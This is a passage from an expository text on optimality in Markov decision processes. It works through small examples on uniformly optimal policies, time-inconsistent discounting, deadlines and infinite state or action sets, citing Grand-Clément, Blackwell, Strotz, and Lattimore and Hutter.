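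Even a small probability of starting in B makes work/wait suboptimal. If the agent starts in B with probability 0.01 and in A otherwise, work/collect and invest/collect are each worth 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.02, while work/wait is worth 1.98. An algorithm that accepts any policy within 0.05 of the best could still return work/wait.

The starting distribution doesn't have to cover every state if the agent has some chance of reaching the others whatever policy it follows. Suppose that working in A accidentally takes the agent to B with probability 0.1. Every policy then has a chance of visiting B from A, so by the bound above, any memoryless policy that is optimal from A is optimal from every state. In this version, the agent earns about 1.82 from A with work/wait, compared with 2.19 with work/collect.

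### Mixing two optimal policies

The policies that are optimal from A do not form a convex set, unlike the policies that are optimal from every state. A memoryless policy is optimal from A if it always works in A or if it always collects in B. Work/wait meets the first condition and invest/collect meets the second. An agent that mixes them by flipping a fair coin in each state meets neither, because it sometimes goes to B and sometimes waits there. Its utility from A is 1.5 instead of 2.

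Grand-Clément proves the point with a problem that has five states and no randomness. Here the two actions are called "left" and "right".

| State | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | State 1 | State 2 |
| State 1 | Goal | Trap |
| State 2 | Trap | Goal |

Once the agent reaches the goal or the trap, it stays there forever. The goal gives a reward of 1 on every step, and everything else gives 0. An agent that always goes left reaches the goal through state 1, and one that always goes right reaches it through state 2. Both policies are optimal from the start, although each would act badly in the state it skips. An agent that flips a fair coin in every state ends up in the trap half the time. With γ = 1/2, always going left and always going right each have utility 1/2 from the start, and flipping the coin has utility 1/4.

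If the agent instead flips the coin once, at the start, and then sticks to "always left" or "always right", it always reaches the goal. *The Fundamental Theorem* explains that the utility from a fixed start is linear in the discounted counts of the occupancy measure. So if two policies are optimal from the start, the average of their counts is also optimal, and the optimal counts form a convex set even though the optimal policies do not. Here, the memoryless policy with the average counts flips a coin at the start, goes left in state 1 and goes right in state 2.

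Counts don't determine what to do in states the agent never visits. Working forever from A gives a count of 2 for working and 0 for every other action. In B, dividing an action's count by the state's total gives 0/0, so any choice is allowed there, and Grand-Clément gives all actions equal probability. The agent then collects in B with probability 1/2, so its utility from B is 8/3 by the formula above. The resulting policy is still optimal from A.

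Judging a policy only from its start can also mislead a search for a better one. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the agent has to change its action in two states before the utility from the start improves at all. The two-state problem behaves in the same way at γ = 0.9:

| Policy | Utility from A | Utility from B |
|---|---|---|
| work/wait | 10 | 0 |
| invest/wait | 0 | 0 |
| work/collect | 10 | 12 |
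| invest/collect | 14.2 | 15.8 |

Starting from work/wait, changing either action alone doesn't raise the utility from A, so a search that judges policies only by their utility from A stops there. Howard's method, which compares actions in every state, switches from waiting to collecting because this raises the utility of B to 12. Investing is then worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, compared with 10 for working, so the method switches that action too. In general, if a memoryless policy is not best from every state, there is a state where changing its action raises that state's utility without lowering any other's.

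### A linear program that counts only the start

The linear program in the previous section minimises the sum of the numbers for all states. Grand-Clément shows that if the agent always starts in the same state, minimising only the number for that state can lead to a policy that is not optimal even from there.

In his example, γ = 1/2 and the agent chooses at the start between a safe state and a gamble. The safe state pays 1/2 on every step forever, which is worth 1. The gamble leads to a winning state, worth 2, or a losing state, worth −2. With the better of two actions, the agent wins with probability 3/4, so the gamble is worth

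1/2 × (3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2) = 1/2.

From the start, going to the safe state is worth 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and going to the gamble is worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the agent should go to the safe state.

We now minimise only the number for the start. The number for the safe state must be at least 1, and the number for the start must be at least half of that, so the minimum is 1/2. The number for the gamble must be at least 1/2, but any value up to 1 gives the same minimum, so the solver may return any of them. If it returns 1, both actions at the start score 1/2, and a greedy policy may choose the gamble and earn 1/4 when it could have earned 1/2.

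The program still gives the correct utility for the start. The mistake comes from using the other utilities to choose an action. Russell and Norvig remark, in a passage on saving computation, that someone who doesn't intend to jump off a cliff shouldn't worry about the exact value of what comes after. The exact value indeed doesn't matter, but an overestimate can make the jump look worthwhile. Work/wait has the opposite error. Its utility for B is too low, which does no harm when starting from A.

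Giving every state a positive weight in the objective fixes this. Any numbers that satisfy the constraints are at least as high as the true utilities in every state, so with positive weights only the true utilities minimize the objective. A second linear program, whose variables are the occupancy counts, also avoids the problem. Its solution always yields a policy that is optimal from the given start, though not necessarily from other states.

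### Plans for situations that never arise

Grand-Clément compares uniform optimality with subgame perfect equilibrium, a concept from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the players move in turns, such an equilibrium can include a foolish plan for a position that never arises. For example, a shop may threaten a ruinous price war if a rival opens next door. If the rival believes the threat and stays away, the shop never has to carry it out. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such plans because its strategies must form an equilibrium from every position that play could reach.

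Work/wait, with its foolish plan for B, is like the first kind of equilibrium, and work/collect is like the second. But the shop's threat changes what the rival does, so different Nash equilibria of the same game can give the shop different profits. In the agent's problem, nobody reacts to the plan for B. All policies that are optimal from A earn exactly 2 from A, and a bad plan for B matters only if the agent reaches B.

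Grand-Clément limits the comparison to policies without memory. Suppose an agent works in A and collects in B, but would wait in B forever if it had ever waited before. It never waits, whichever state it starts in, so its utilities are 2 from A and 4 from B, and it is best from every state. Yet after one accidental wait, it would earn 0 from B instead of 4. Subgame perfection would exclude this plan because it requires a plan to be best after every history, including one with an accidental wait. A memoryless policy cannot have this flaw, because it acts the same way on every visit to B.

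## A deadline, and discounting that changes with delay

With a deadline, the best policy can depend on the starting state, as a footnote in Russell and Norvig's *Making Complex Decisions* notes. If the agent knows how much time is left and can act on it, a single policy is again best from every state. Knowing the time doesn't solve the problem if the discount rate changes with the delay before a reward.

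### Two steps and no discounting

Suppose the agent in the two-state problem acts twice and then stops, and its utility is the undiscounted sum of its rewards. The table shows the policies that do not depend on the time step.

| Policy (in A / in B) | Rewards from A | Utility from A | Rewards from B | Utility from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work/collect | 1, 1 | 2 | 3, 1 | 4 |
| invest/collect | 0, 3 | 3 | 3, 0 | 3 |
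| work/wait | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| invest/wait | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Invest/collect is best from A and work/collect is best from B, so none of the four policies is best from both. Randomising doesn't help. An agent that works in A with probability p and always collects in B has a utility of 3 − 2p + p² from A and 3 + p from B. The utility from A is highest at p = 0, and from B at p = 1.

Investing is worthwhile only if the agent has another step in which to collect, so in A it should invest with two steps left and work with one step left. A policy that ignores the number of steps left has to treat both cases alike. Russell and Norvig give a similar example, in which an agent in a small grid world is close to a good exit and a bad one. With three steps left, it has to take the short route past the bad exit, but with 100 it can take the long, safe route.

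If the agent can see how many steps are left, it can invest in A with two steps left, work in A with one step left, and always collect in B. It then earns 0 + 3 = 3 starting from A and 3 + 1 = 4 starting from B, so one policy is optimal from both states.

### Backward induction

To find such a policy for any deadline, we start at the end and work backwards. Let U_n(s) be the highest expected total the agent can earn from s with n steps left. With no steps left the total is 0, and otherwise

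U_n(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) U_(n−1)(s′) ].

In the two-state problem, this gives the following scores.

| Steps left | Work in A | Invest in A | U_n(A) | Collect in B | Wait in B | U_n(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

We can prove by induction that these numbers are right. Suppose that the row for n − 1 steps is correct and that some policy attains it in both states. With n steps left, whatever action the agent takes, it gets the immediate reward and then at most U_(n−1) in the next state. So it cannot get more than the highest score in the new row. It gets exactly that much by taking the highest-scoring action and then following the policy that attains the previous row.

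*Dynamic Programming Proof*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the same argument as a chain of inequalities, with costs instead of rewards. The chain uses only the monotonicity of the Bellman operator, not contraction, so γ can be 1. The equations also have only one solution (Van Roy, 2025, *Value Functions*), because the row for zero steps is fixed and each row determines the next.

Policies that are best from every pair of a state and a number of steps left have the same utility from each pair, by the same two-line argument as before. For example, working and investing tie in A with three steps left. The agent earns 4 whether it works, invests and then collects, or invests, collects and then works.

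No policy that ignores how many steps are left earns 4 from A in three steps. Deterministic policies of this kind earn at most 3. An agent that works in A with probability 0.42 and always collects in B earns about 3.38, so randomizing only partly makes up for ignoring the time left.

### Putting the clock into the state

We can also treat the number of steps left as part of the state. The two-step problem then has the states (A, 2), (B, 2), (A, 1) and (B, 1), and an end state where nothing more happens. For instance, investing when in (A, 2) leads to (B, 1). A policy that depends only on the current state can now choose different actions depending on how many steps are left.

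The theorem for discounted problems requires γ below 1, but we can apply it to this undiscounted problem by rescaling the rewards. Let γ = 1/2 and double all rewards in the states with one step left, so that working there gives a reward of 2 and collecting gives 6. From (A, 2), investing and then collecting is still worth 0 + 1/2 × 6 = 3. The utilities from (A, 1) and (B, 1) double, which doesn't change how the policies rank. With a longer deadline, we double the rewards again at each further step.

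The problem now meets all the conditions of the theorem, so the theorem's conclusions hold again. The original states didn't meet those conditions because they left out something that affects the future, like the battery's age in Sutton and Barto's robot example.

### Weights that restart at every step

An agent with no deadline might give weight 1 to an immediate reward and weight 1/2 to any later reward, however late. This is an extreme case of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson later popularized among economists.

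The agent moves from state S to state M without a reward. In M, it can take a reward of 2 immediately or wait one step for a reward of 3. Nothing happens after that.

| Policy | Utility from S | Utility from M |
|---|---|---|
| Take in M | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 2 |
| Wait in M | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 |

Waiting is best from S and taking is best from M. The true utilities are 1.5 and 2, and no policy that looks only at the current state attains both.

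An agent with memory could attain both utilities by waiting in M if it started in S and taking the reward of 2 if it started in M. But if it starts in S and reconsiders when it reaches M, the reward of 2 is now immediate and has weight 1, so the agent prefers it to waiting. Adding a clock to the state doesn't remove this conflict, because the agent's weights restart at every step, whatever the clock shows. With a deadline, by contrast, the agent values a reward on the last step equally at every earlier step.

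### Where the existence proof fails

The existence proof uses the recursive equation for a policy's utility, which no longer holds. For the policy that waits, M has utility 1.5, so with γ = 1/2 the equation would give S a utility of 0.75. The correct utility is 1.5, because the utility of M already includes a factor of 1/2 for the delay and the equation halves the reward a second time.

Exponential weights avoid this because the weight for two successive delays is the product of the weights for each. Hyperbolic weights such as 1/(1 + delay) lack this property, which *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) identifies as the reason Bellman's principle of optimality fails for them.

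We can still write down the Bellman operator with γ = 1/2, and it is still a monotone contraction with one fixed point. If W is the state in which the agent receives the 3, the fixed point is 3 for W, 2 for M and 1 for S. The greedy policy takes the 2 in M, and its utilities equal these values. The proof fails at the step showing that no other policy does better, because waiting in M earns 1.5 from S.

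That step adds up one equation for each time and relies on the utilities of later states cancelling. Under the fixed point, waiting in M has a shortfall of 0.5, which has weight 1/2, so the shortfall formula gives the waiting policy a utility of 1 − 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.75 from S. But the terms for W don't cancel here. The utility of W has weight 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in the equation for M and weight 1/2 in its own equation. The weights differ by 1/4 and the utility of W is 3, so the formula's answer is too low by 1/4 × 3 = 0.75.

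### Stationary preferences

Exponential discounting follows from an assumption about preferences. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) derived impatience from a few simple postulates about how someone ranks infinite sequences of consumption. The most important one here is *stationarity*, which means that if two sequences begin with the same item, we can drop it and move everything else one step earlier without changing which sequence is better.

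*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) combines stationarity with a second axiom, that trade-offs between the first two steps don't depend on what comes later. The two axioms and some technical conditions hold exactly when the agent ranks sequences by a sum of utilities with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, for a single γ between 0 and 1. The paper also repairs Koopmans' mathematics, since Koopmans never stated which sequences the preferences cover and unintentionally forced utility to be bounded.

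If the agent ranks reward sequences by a weighted sum w_0 r_0 + w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + …, the weights must be exponential. Putting the same reward in front of two sequences moves every other reward one step later, so its weight changes from w_t to w_(t+1). Stationarity requires the old and new weights to rank all sequences the same way, which is possible only if they are proportional. So w_(t+1) = γ w_t for some fixed γ, and with w_0 = 1 this gives w_t = γ^t.

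The weights 1, 1/2, 1/2 fail this test. The sequence (2, 0) is worth 2 and (0, 3) is worth 1.5. With a 0 in front, the sequences become (0, 2, 0), worth 1, and (0, 0, 3), worth 1.5, so the order reverses. The first pair is the agent's two options as seen from M, and the second pair is the same options as seen from S.

If utility is assumed to be a weighted sum of rewards, stationarity leaves only two coherent ways to assign utilities to sequences, plain sums and discounted sums. Russell and Norvig attribute this result to stationarity alone. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, points out that without the weighted-sum assumption, stationarity also allows more general recursive utilities. For example, the utility of a sequence could be r_0 + γ(r_0) × (utility of the rest), where the discount factor depends on the current reward. These preferences are stationary,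 but the weights aren't exponential.

Our existence proof also works for this example, as long as the discount factor stays below some number less than 1. The utility of a state is still a reward plus a discounted utility of the next state, so the Bellman operator is a monotone contraction and the later terms cancel as before. The proof depends on this recursion, and exponential weights are the simplest way to get it.

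### Plans that the agent later abandons

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can reconsider the plan later. The person weights each moment's utility by how far it is from the present. They will generally depart from the plan that looked best at the start, even if nothing unexpected happens.

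In the best plan, each date's weight times the marginal utility of consumption at that date (the gain from consuming slightly more) is the same. If the person plans again later, the weights shift forward in time, and the old plan is still best only if the shift leaves the relative weights of all future dates unchanged. For this to hold whenever the person reconsiders, the weight must fall at a constant percentage rate (exponential discounting). Strotz called this the "harmony case". Under exponential discounting, a person who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 makes the same decision in 1957.

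People's discount rates often change with the delay. Many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks.

Strotz distinguished the distance of a date from the date itself. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is soon or because it is their birthday, and only the weight that comes from nearness changes as the day approaches. His model lets utility depend on the calendar date in any way, and his result that consistent plans require exponential discounting applies only to the weights that depend on distance. People often leave out this restriction when they summarise the result. Drouhin develops the point by proving that, with additive utility, consistent plans require the date of the decision to multiply the utility of all future dates by the same factor, which is possible without exponential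 discounting.

### Which discount schemes keep plans consistent

Lattimore and Hutter answer this question for step-by-step decisions in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013). Their agent may use a different list of weights at every time k. They call a scheme *time consistent* if, in every environment, the same policies are optimal under all of these lists. A scheme is time consistent exactly when the list at each time k is proportional to the original list from time k on.

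Proportional weights rank all policies in the same way, which proves one direction. To prove the other, suppose the agent changes how much weight it gives a later date relative to an earlier one. We can then offer it a smaller reward on the earlier date and a larger one on the later date, with the ratio of the smaller to the larger between the old and new weights. In our example, the relative weight is 1 as seen from S and 1/2 as seen from M, and the ratio of the rewards is 2/3, so the agent reverses its choice.

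| Scheme | Weight at time k of a reward at time t | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric (exponential) | γ^t | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 before a fixed date, then 0 | Yes |
| Power | 1/t^β, with β above 1 | Yes |
| Constant horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |

A fixed lifetime is a deadline, so a clock was enough to solve the two-step problem. With a constant horizon, the deadline moves one step later every time the agent takes a step.

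With power discounting, an agent can become more patient with age and still keep to its plans. Take β = 2 and let the agent start in A of the two-state problem at time 1. The weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, so the ratio of each weight to the one before rises from 1/4 to 4/9 to 9/16. The best plan is to work at times 1 and 2, and from time 3 on to alternate between investing and collecting. The agent knows at time 1 that this plan is best, and still agrees at time 3.

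The clock never stops in such a problem, so adding it to the state creates infinitely many states, and the theorem for finite problems no longer applies. Lattimore and Hutter use a different method to prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the weights have a finite sum. They assume that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Inconsistent weights can lead to bad behaviour. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can stop and collect a reward that grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. With a constant horizon of two steps, the agent always prefers to stop at the next step, when the reward will be slightly higher. It therefore never stops, and it earns nothing, whereas an exponential discounter stops after finitely many steps.

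Small inconsistencies in discounting cause little loss. Measured by the agent's initial weights, the loss is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next. For example, an agent with γ = 1/2 that ignores everything ten or more steps ahead loses at most about 0.002 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in a simple Markov decision process and reproduced several of the theoretical predictions.

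### Consistency without stationarity

Stationarity concerns choices made on one date, while time consistency concerns choices made on different dates. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, adds a third property, *time invariance*, under which preferences depend only on how far away each payment is, not on the date of the decision. Any two of the three properties imply the third. The agent in S and M is time invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be consistent. An agent with a fixed deadline is consistent but neither stationary nor time invariant.

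Halevy tested the distinction on economics students, who chose between $10 or $100 on one date and a different amount a week later. Some choices were about payments four weeks away, and the students made these choices again after the four weeks had passed. More than half the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so their preferences must have changed with the date. Inconsistent behaviour is therefore weak evidence for any particular discount function.

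### When the agent foresees its change of mind

Strotz described two strategies for people who know that they will abandon their plans. They can bind themselves in advance, as he did by having his university pay his nine-month salary over twelve months. In S, our agent would give up as much as 0.5 in immediate reward to guarantee that it waits in M. If it cannot bind itself, it can choose the best plan among those it will follow. Suppose it could also leave S for an immediate reward of 1.2. An agent that expects to wait in M goes there, because waiting is worth 1.5 from S, but then takes the 2, which was worth only 1 from S. An agent that foresees that it will take the 2 leaves S for the 1.2 instead.

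Lattimore and Hutter treat the second strategy as a game in which the agent at each time is a separate player. They prove that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists under their assumptions. A later paper, *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, takes the same approach to agents whose discount factor changes over time.

But equilibrium policies don't have to agree on utilities. If we raise the reward for waiting in M from 3 to 4, taking and waiting are both worth 2 from M. Either choice is part of an equilibrium, but from S, taking is worth 1 and waiting is worth 2. With exponential discounting, a tie in M would also be a tie from S.

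The agent with a horizon of two steps has the same problem. Its game has exactly two equilibrium policies, one that stops at odd times and one that stops at even times. Starting at time 1, the first earns 1/2 and the second earns 2/3. If the weights are time consistent, all the players have the same preferences. Lattimore and Hutter prove that every equilibrium policy then has the same utility as an optimal one.

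## Infinitely many actions or states

The existence proof for discounted problems relies on choosing, in each state, an action with the highest score. With infinitely many actions there may be no such action, and then no policy is best from every state. The true utility of a state still exists as the least upper bound of the utilities that policies achieve from it, and policies that come close to this bound in every state nearly agree on utility.

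### A maximum that no policy attains

Suppose a problem has one state, in which the agent names a positive whole number n, receives a reward of 1 − 1/n, and stops. *The Fundamental Theorem* uses these rewards to show that a greedy action may not exist. Naming 10 gives a reward of 0.9 and naming 100 gives 0.99, but the next number always gives more. Randomising doesn't help. If the agent names n with probability p_n, the expected reward is 1 − Σ p_n/n, which is below 1 because at least one p_n is positive.

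The set argmax_π U^π is therefore empty, so a textbook definition of the true utility as the utility of an optimal policy leaves this state's utility undefined. The policies' utilities still have a least upper bound, or supremum, of 1. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (Adelman and Olivares-Nadal, 2024) defines the value of a state as a supremum and uses a supremum over actions instead of a maximum in the Bellman equation. Here that equation is U = sup (1 − 1/n), whose only solution is U = 1.

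If one state has no best action, choices in another state can be affected. Suppose the two-state problem with γ = 1/2 has infinitely many versions of "collect", where version n pays 3 − 1/n and leads to A. The true utilities of A and B are still 2 and 4. Working forever attains 2 from A, but no policy attains 4 from B. Investing in A scores 4/2 = 2 under the true utilities, so it appears to tie with working. But an agent that always invests in A and uses version n in B earns only 2 − 2/(3n) from A. Investing has no shortfall itself, but every action in B has one, so an agent that invests must lose some utility on the next step.

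### Policies that come within ε

A policy is *ε-optimal* from every state if its utility in each state s is at least U(s) − ε. Grand-Clément calls this "uniformly ε-optimal". With bounded rewards and countably many states (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), such a policy exists for every ε above 0.

To construct one, measure each action's shortfall from the supremum of the scores in its state. By the definition of a supremum, every state has an action with a shortfall of at most ε(1 − γ). An agent that always takes such an action loses at most

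ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε

in total, by the shortfall formula. This policy needs neither memory nor randomness. In the modified two-state problem, version 200 of collecting has a shortfall of 0.005, so an agent that always uses it stays within 0.01 of the true utilities whether it works or invests in A.

If π and π′ are both ε-optimal from every state, then U^π(s) and U^π′(s) both lie between U(s) − ε and U(s), because no policy exceeds the true utility. They therefore differ by at most ε. The bound would be 2ε if a policy's utility could also be above U(s) by up to ε. In the one-state problem, the utilities of naming 10 and naming 100 are both within 0.1 of the true utility, and they differ by 0.09.

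The agreement becomes exact in the limit. For any sequence of policies whose largest loss in any state shrinks to zero, the utilities converge to U. The policies themselves don't have to converge. In the one-state problem, for example, the numbers that the agent names grow without limit, and no policy names infinity.

### Acting on approximate utilities

The shortfall formula also explains the earlier bound of 2εγ/(1 − γ) on the loss of an agent that acts greedily on a guess V, where ε is the largest error of V in any state. Such errors move each score by at most γε. So if a is the greedy action for V in some state and a′ is any other action there, then

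score of a under U ≥ score of a under V − γε

≥ score of a′ under V − γε

≥ score of a′ under U − 2γε.

The greedy action therefore has a shortfall of at most 2γε, and adding up the discounted shortfalls gives the bound.

The original two-state problem, with its single "collect" action, can reach this bound. At γ = 1/2, the true utilities are (2, 4), so the guess (0, 6) is wrong by 2 in both entries. Under this guess, in A, investing scores 3 and working scores 1, while in B, collecting and waiting both score 3. A greedy agent may therefore invest in A and then wait in B forever. It then earns 0 from B instead of 4, a loss equal to the bound of 2 × 2 × (1/2)/(1/2) = 4.

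The bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1. For an error of 0.1, it is 0.2 at γ = 1/2, 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 19.8 at γ = 0.99. The actual loss can be much smaller. At γ = 0.9, the best action in each state of the two-state problem scores at least 0.42 higher than the other, so a greedy policy is optimal for any guess with an error below about 0.23. An error of 0.2 therefore causes no loss, although the bound allows a loss of 3.6. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a margin below which errors cause no loss. With infinitely many actions, there can be scores below the supremum but arbitrarily close to it, which leaves no margin.

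If no action attains the highest score under V, the agent can take one whose score is within δ of the supremum. The shortfall is then at most 2γε + δ, and the total loss is at most (2γε + δ)/(1 − γ).

We can also use the bound to calculate how many Bellman updates are enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, and we want a greedy policy that loses at most 0.1. The bound guarantees this if the guess is within ε = 0.1 × 0.1/1.8, or about 0.0056, of the true utilities. By a formula in *The Fundamental Theorem*, we can get that close by starting from the guess "0 everywhere" and doing ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/ln(1/γ) updates, which rounds up to 72 here.

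### Solutions that grow without bound

Infinitely many states allow false solutions of the Bellman equation. Let the states be 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state n the agent has to move to n + 1, and it never receives a reward, so the true utility is 0 everywhere. The Bellman equation is U(n) = γU(n + 1), and for every number c the function

U(n) = c γ^(−n)

solves it. With γ = 1/2 and c = 1, the supposed utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each is half the next one, so each step confirms the one before it, although the agent never receives anything. Economists know the same pattern as a speculative bubble, in which only tomorrow's higher price justifies today's price.

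The contraction proof compares two guesses by their largest gap. The gap between 0 and 2^n has no finite upper bound, so we can't conclude anything from the fact that an update halves it. The shortfall argument fails because of the leftover term, the discounted utility of the state at time t. An agent that starts in state n is in state n + t at time t, so the term is γ^t × c γ^(−(n+t)) = c γ^(−n). This term doesn't shrink as t grows, and it equals the entire false utility of state n.

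Acting on a false solution can lose reward. Suppose the agent can also stop in any state and take a reward of 1. The true utility of every state is now 1, because waiting only delays the reward. But 2^n still solves the equation, since moving on gives 2^(n+1)/2 = 2^n, which is more than 1. The greedy policy for this solution always moves on, so it never receives any reward.

The Bellman equation has only one bounded solution. In the problem without rewards, only c = 0 gives a bounded function. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, proves a general version of this result for a suitable set of bounded functions that the Bellman operator maps into itself. His theorem assumes that some policy picks an action with the highest score in every state, so it doesn't cover the problem with rewards 1 − 1/n. The solution is unique even without that assumption, because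 the operator is a contraction whether it uses a supremum or a maximum.

Bounded rewards guarantee that the true utility is bounded. Without them, it may be infinite or undefined. Suppose γ = 1/2 and the only action in state n leads to state n + 1 with reward 2^n. Every step then contributes the same discounted amount, so the total is infinite. If the rewards also alternate in sign, the running total alternates between two values and has no limit.

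Some policies can have a utility of minus infinity even when the true utility is finite. *The Fundamental Theorem* gives the linear quadratic regulator, a standard steering problem in control theory, as the simplest case. In one version, the agent's distance from its target doubles at every step unless it steers, and each step carries a penalty equal to the square of the distance. If the agent never steers, the penalty quadruples at each step while discounting only halves its weight, so the policy's utility is minus infinity. If steering carries no penalty, the agent can return to the target at once and is penalized only for the first step.

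Boundedness is sufficient for uniqueness, but requiring it can exclude the right answer. If the move out of state n pays n and γ = 1/2, the true utility is 2n + 2, which is finite but unbounded. The other solutions are 2n + 2 + c2^n. Following Blackwell, Schal (1972) notes in *On Continuous Dynamic Programming with Discrete Time-Parameter* that when no reward is negative, the true utility is the smallest solution that is never negative. This is because the leftover term cannot be negative if the solution never is, so no policy can earn more than the solution's value. In this example, a negative c makes the solution negative for large n, so the smallest permitted value is c = 0.

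### What Blackwell proved in 1965

Blackwell's *Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives different results for action sets of different sizes. Furukawa's *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws* (1968) summarises them. The results assume that rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, and in each case the policy depends only on the current state.

| Set of actions | Policy that exists |
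|---|---|
| Finite | One that is best from every state |
| Countable | For every ε > 0, one that is ε-optimal from every state |
| General | For every ε > 0 and every distribution p of the starting state, one that is ε-optimal except from a set of states with probability 0 under p |

The one-state problem shows why the result for countable sets needs an ε. The exceptions in the last row have a different cause. If the states are all the numbers from 0 to 1, for example, the uniform distribution cannot give every set of states a probability. Blackwell therefore used *Borel sets*, which include the intervals and all sets built from them by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. He allowed only policies that are measurable with respect to these sets, so that the expected rewards exist.

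Light retells an example of Blackwell's in which states and actions are both numbers from 0 to 1. Some Borel sets of pairs (s, a) have a projection onto the state axis that is not a Borel set. In the example, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its state and action form a pair in one such set and 0 otherwise, and the problem ends after one step. The projection E of that set contains exactly the states in which some action earns a reward of 1.

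From any state in E, the agent can earn 1 by a policy that takes one suitable action everywhere, so the true utility in E is 1. But the states from which a given Borel policy has any chance of earning 1 form a Borel set inside E. Since E is not Borel, that set leaves out some state in E, and the policy earns 0 from there. So each state has an optimal policy, but no permitted policy is optimal from every state, or even within 1/2 of the true utility from every state.

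Blackwell's result for general action sets still gives approximate agreement. If two policies are ε-optimal in his sense for the same p, their utilities differ by at most ε, except on a set of starting states with probability 0 under p. If there are countably many states and p gives each one positive probability, the bound holds for every starting state.

Bertsekas and Shreve, in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, remove the exceptions by allowing more policies. They admit *universally measurable* sets, those to which every probability distribution on the Borel sets extends in only one way. The shadow E is such a set. For problems with a deadline and with costs bounded above or below, they show that the larger class contains policies ε-optimal from every state. If, in every state at every step, some action attains the best value, the class also contains an optimal policy. Light's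 theorem covers a discounted version. Bertsekas and Shreve point out that none of this is necessary when chance has only countably many possible outcomes, because every expectation is then a sum.

### When a best action exists

The usual way to guarantee a maximum is to require that the set of actions is *compact* and that rewards and transition probabilities depend continuously on the action. On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints.

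In the one-state problem, the set of whole-number actions becomes compact if we add an action "infinity" that counts as close to all very large numbers. If its reward is 1, the rewards are continuous and the agent has a best action. If its reward is 0, the set is still compact, but the reward drops at infinity and again has no maximum. If its reward is 5, the reward jumps up at infinity, but the agent still has a best action. For rewards, it is therefore enough that they never jump down at a limit, a condition called *upper semicontinuity*.

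Even with a compact action set and continuous rewards, an optimal policy may not exist if the transition probabilities are discontinuous in the action. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff and at each step chooses a number x from 0 to 1, where 1 is the edge. It receives a reward of x, but at x = 1 it falls and earns nothing afterwards. With γ = 1/2, always choosing the same x below 1 gives a utility of 2x, while choosing 1 immediately gives 1. The true utility is 2, but no policy attains it, because the probability of falling jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge.

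Schal proves that an ε-optimal policy that depends only on the current state exists if rewards and transitions are continuous in the action and his other conditions hold, as they do in the discounted case with bounded rewards. If the sets of available actions are also compact, an optimal policy of this kind exists. These results include Blackwell's for finite and countable action sets, because under the discrete topology every function of the action is continuous and the compact sets are exactly the finite ones.

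Schal's continuity condition on transitions requires nearby actions to give every set of next states nearly the same probability. An agent that chooses its exact next position violates this, because two different choices, however close, never lead to the same next state. Light describes another set of conditions, which requires only that the expected value of every bounded continuous function of the next state vary continuously with the action. These conditions cover such an agent, but they also require continuity in the current state, which Schal's do not.

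The whole action set doesn't always have to be compact either. Adelman and Olivares-Nadal use a standard condition under which the actions whose reward is at least a given amount form a compact set. The agent may then choose from all real numbers, for example, if extreme choices have low enough rewards.

If no memoryless policy is optimal, no policy with memory is optimal either. Blackwell proved in *On Stationary Policies* (1970) that if there is an optimal policy, there is one that looks only at the current state, according to the abstract in Celebratio Mathematica, an online archive of mathematicians' work. With countably many states and bounded rewards, the shortfall formula gives a short proof. A policy that attains the true utility from every state must begin in each state with an action that has no shortfall. So every state has such an action, and choosing one for each state gives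 a memoryless policy that has no shortfall and is therefore optimal.

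## A grid world with exits and no discounting

When a task is sure to end, plain sums of rewards are finite and γ can be 1. The main example in Russell and Norvig's *Making Complex Decisions* is such a task. Its optimal policy changes several times as the rewards change, and at nearly every change the old and new policies have the same utilities. But if the agent can instead go on forever, the Bellman equation may have many solutions, and a policy that is greedy for the true utility may collect no reward.

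### The grid and its utilities

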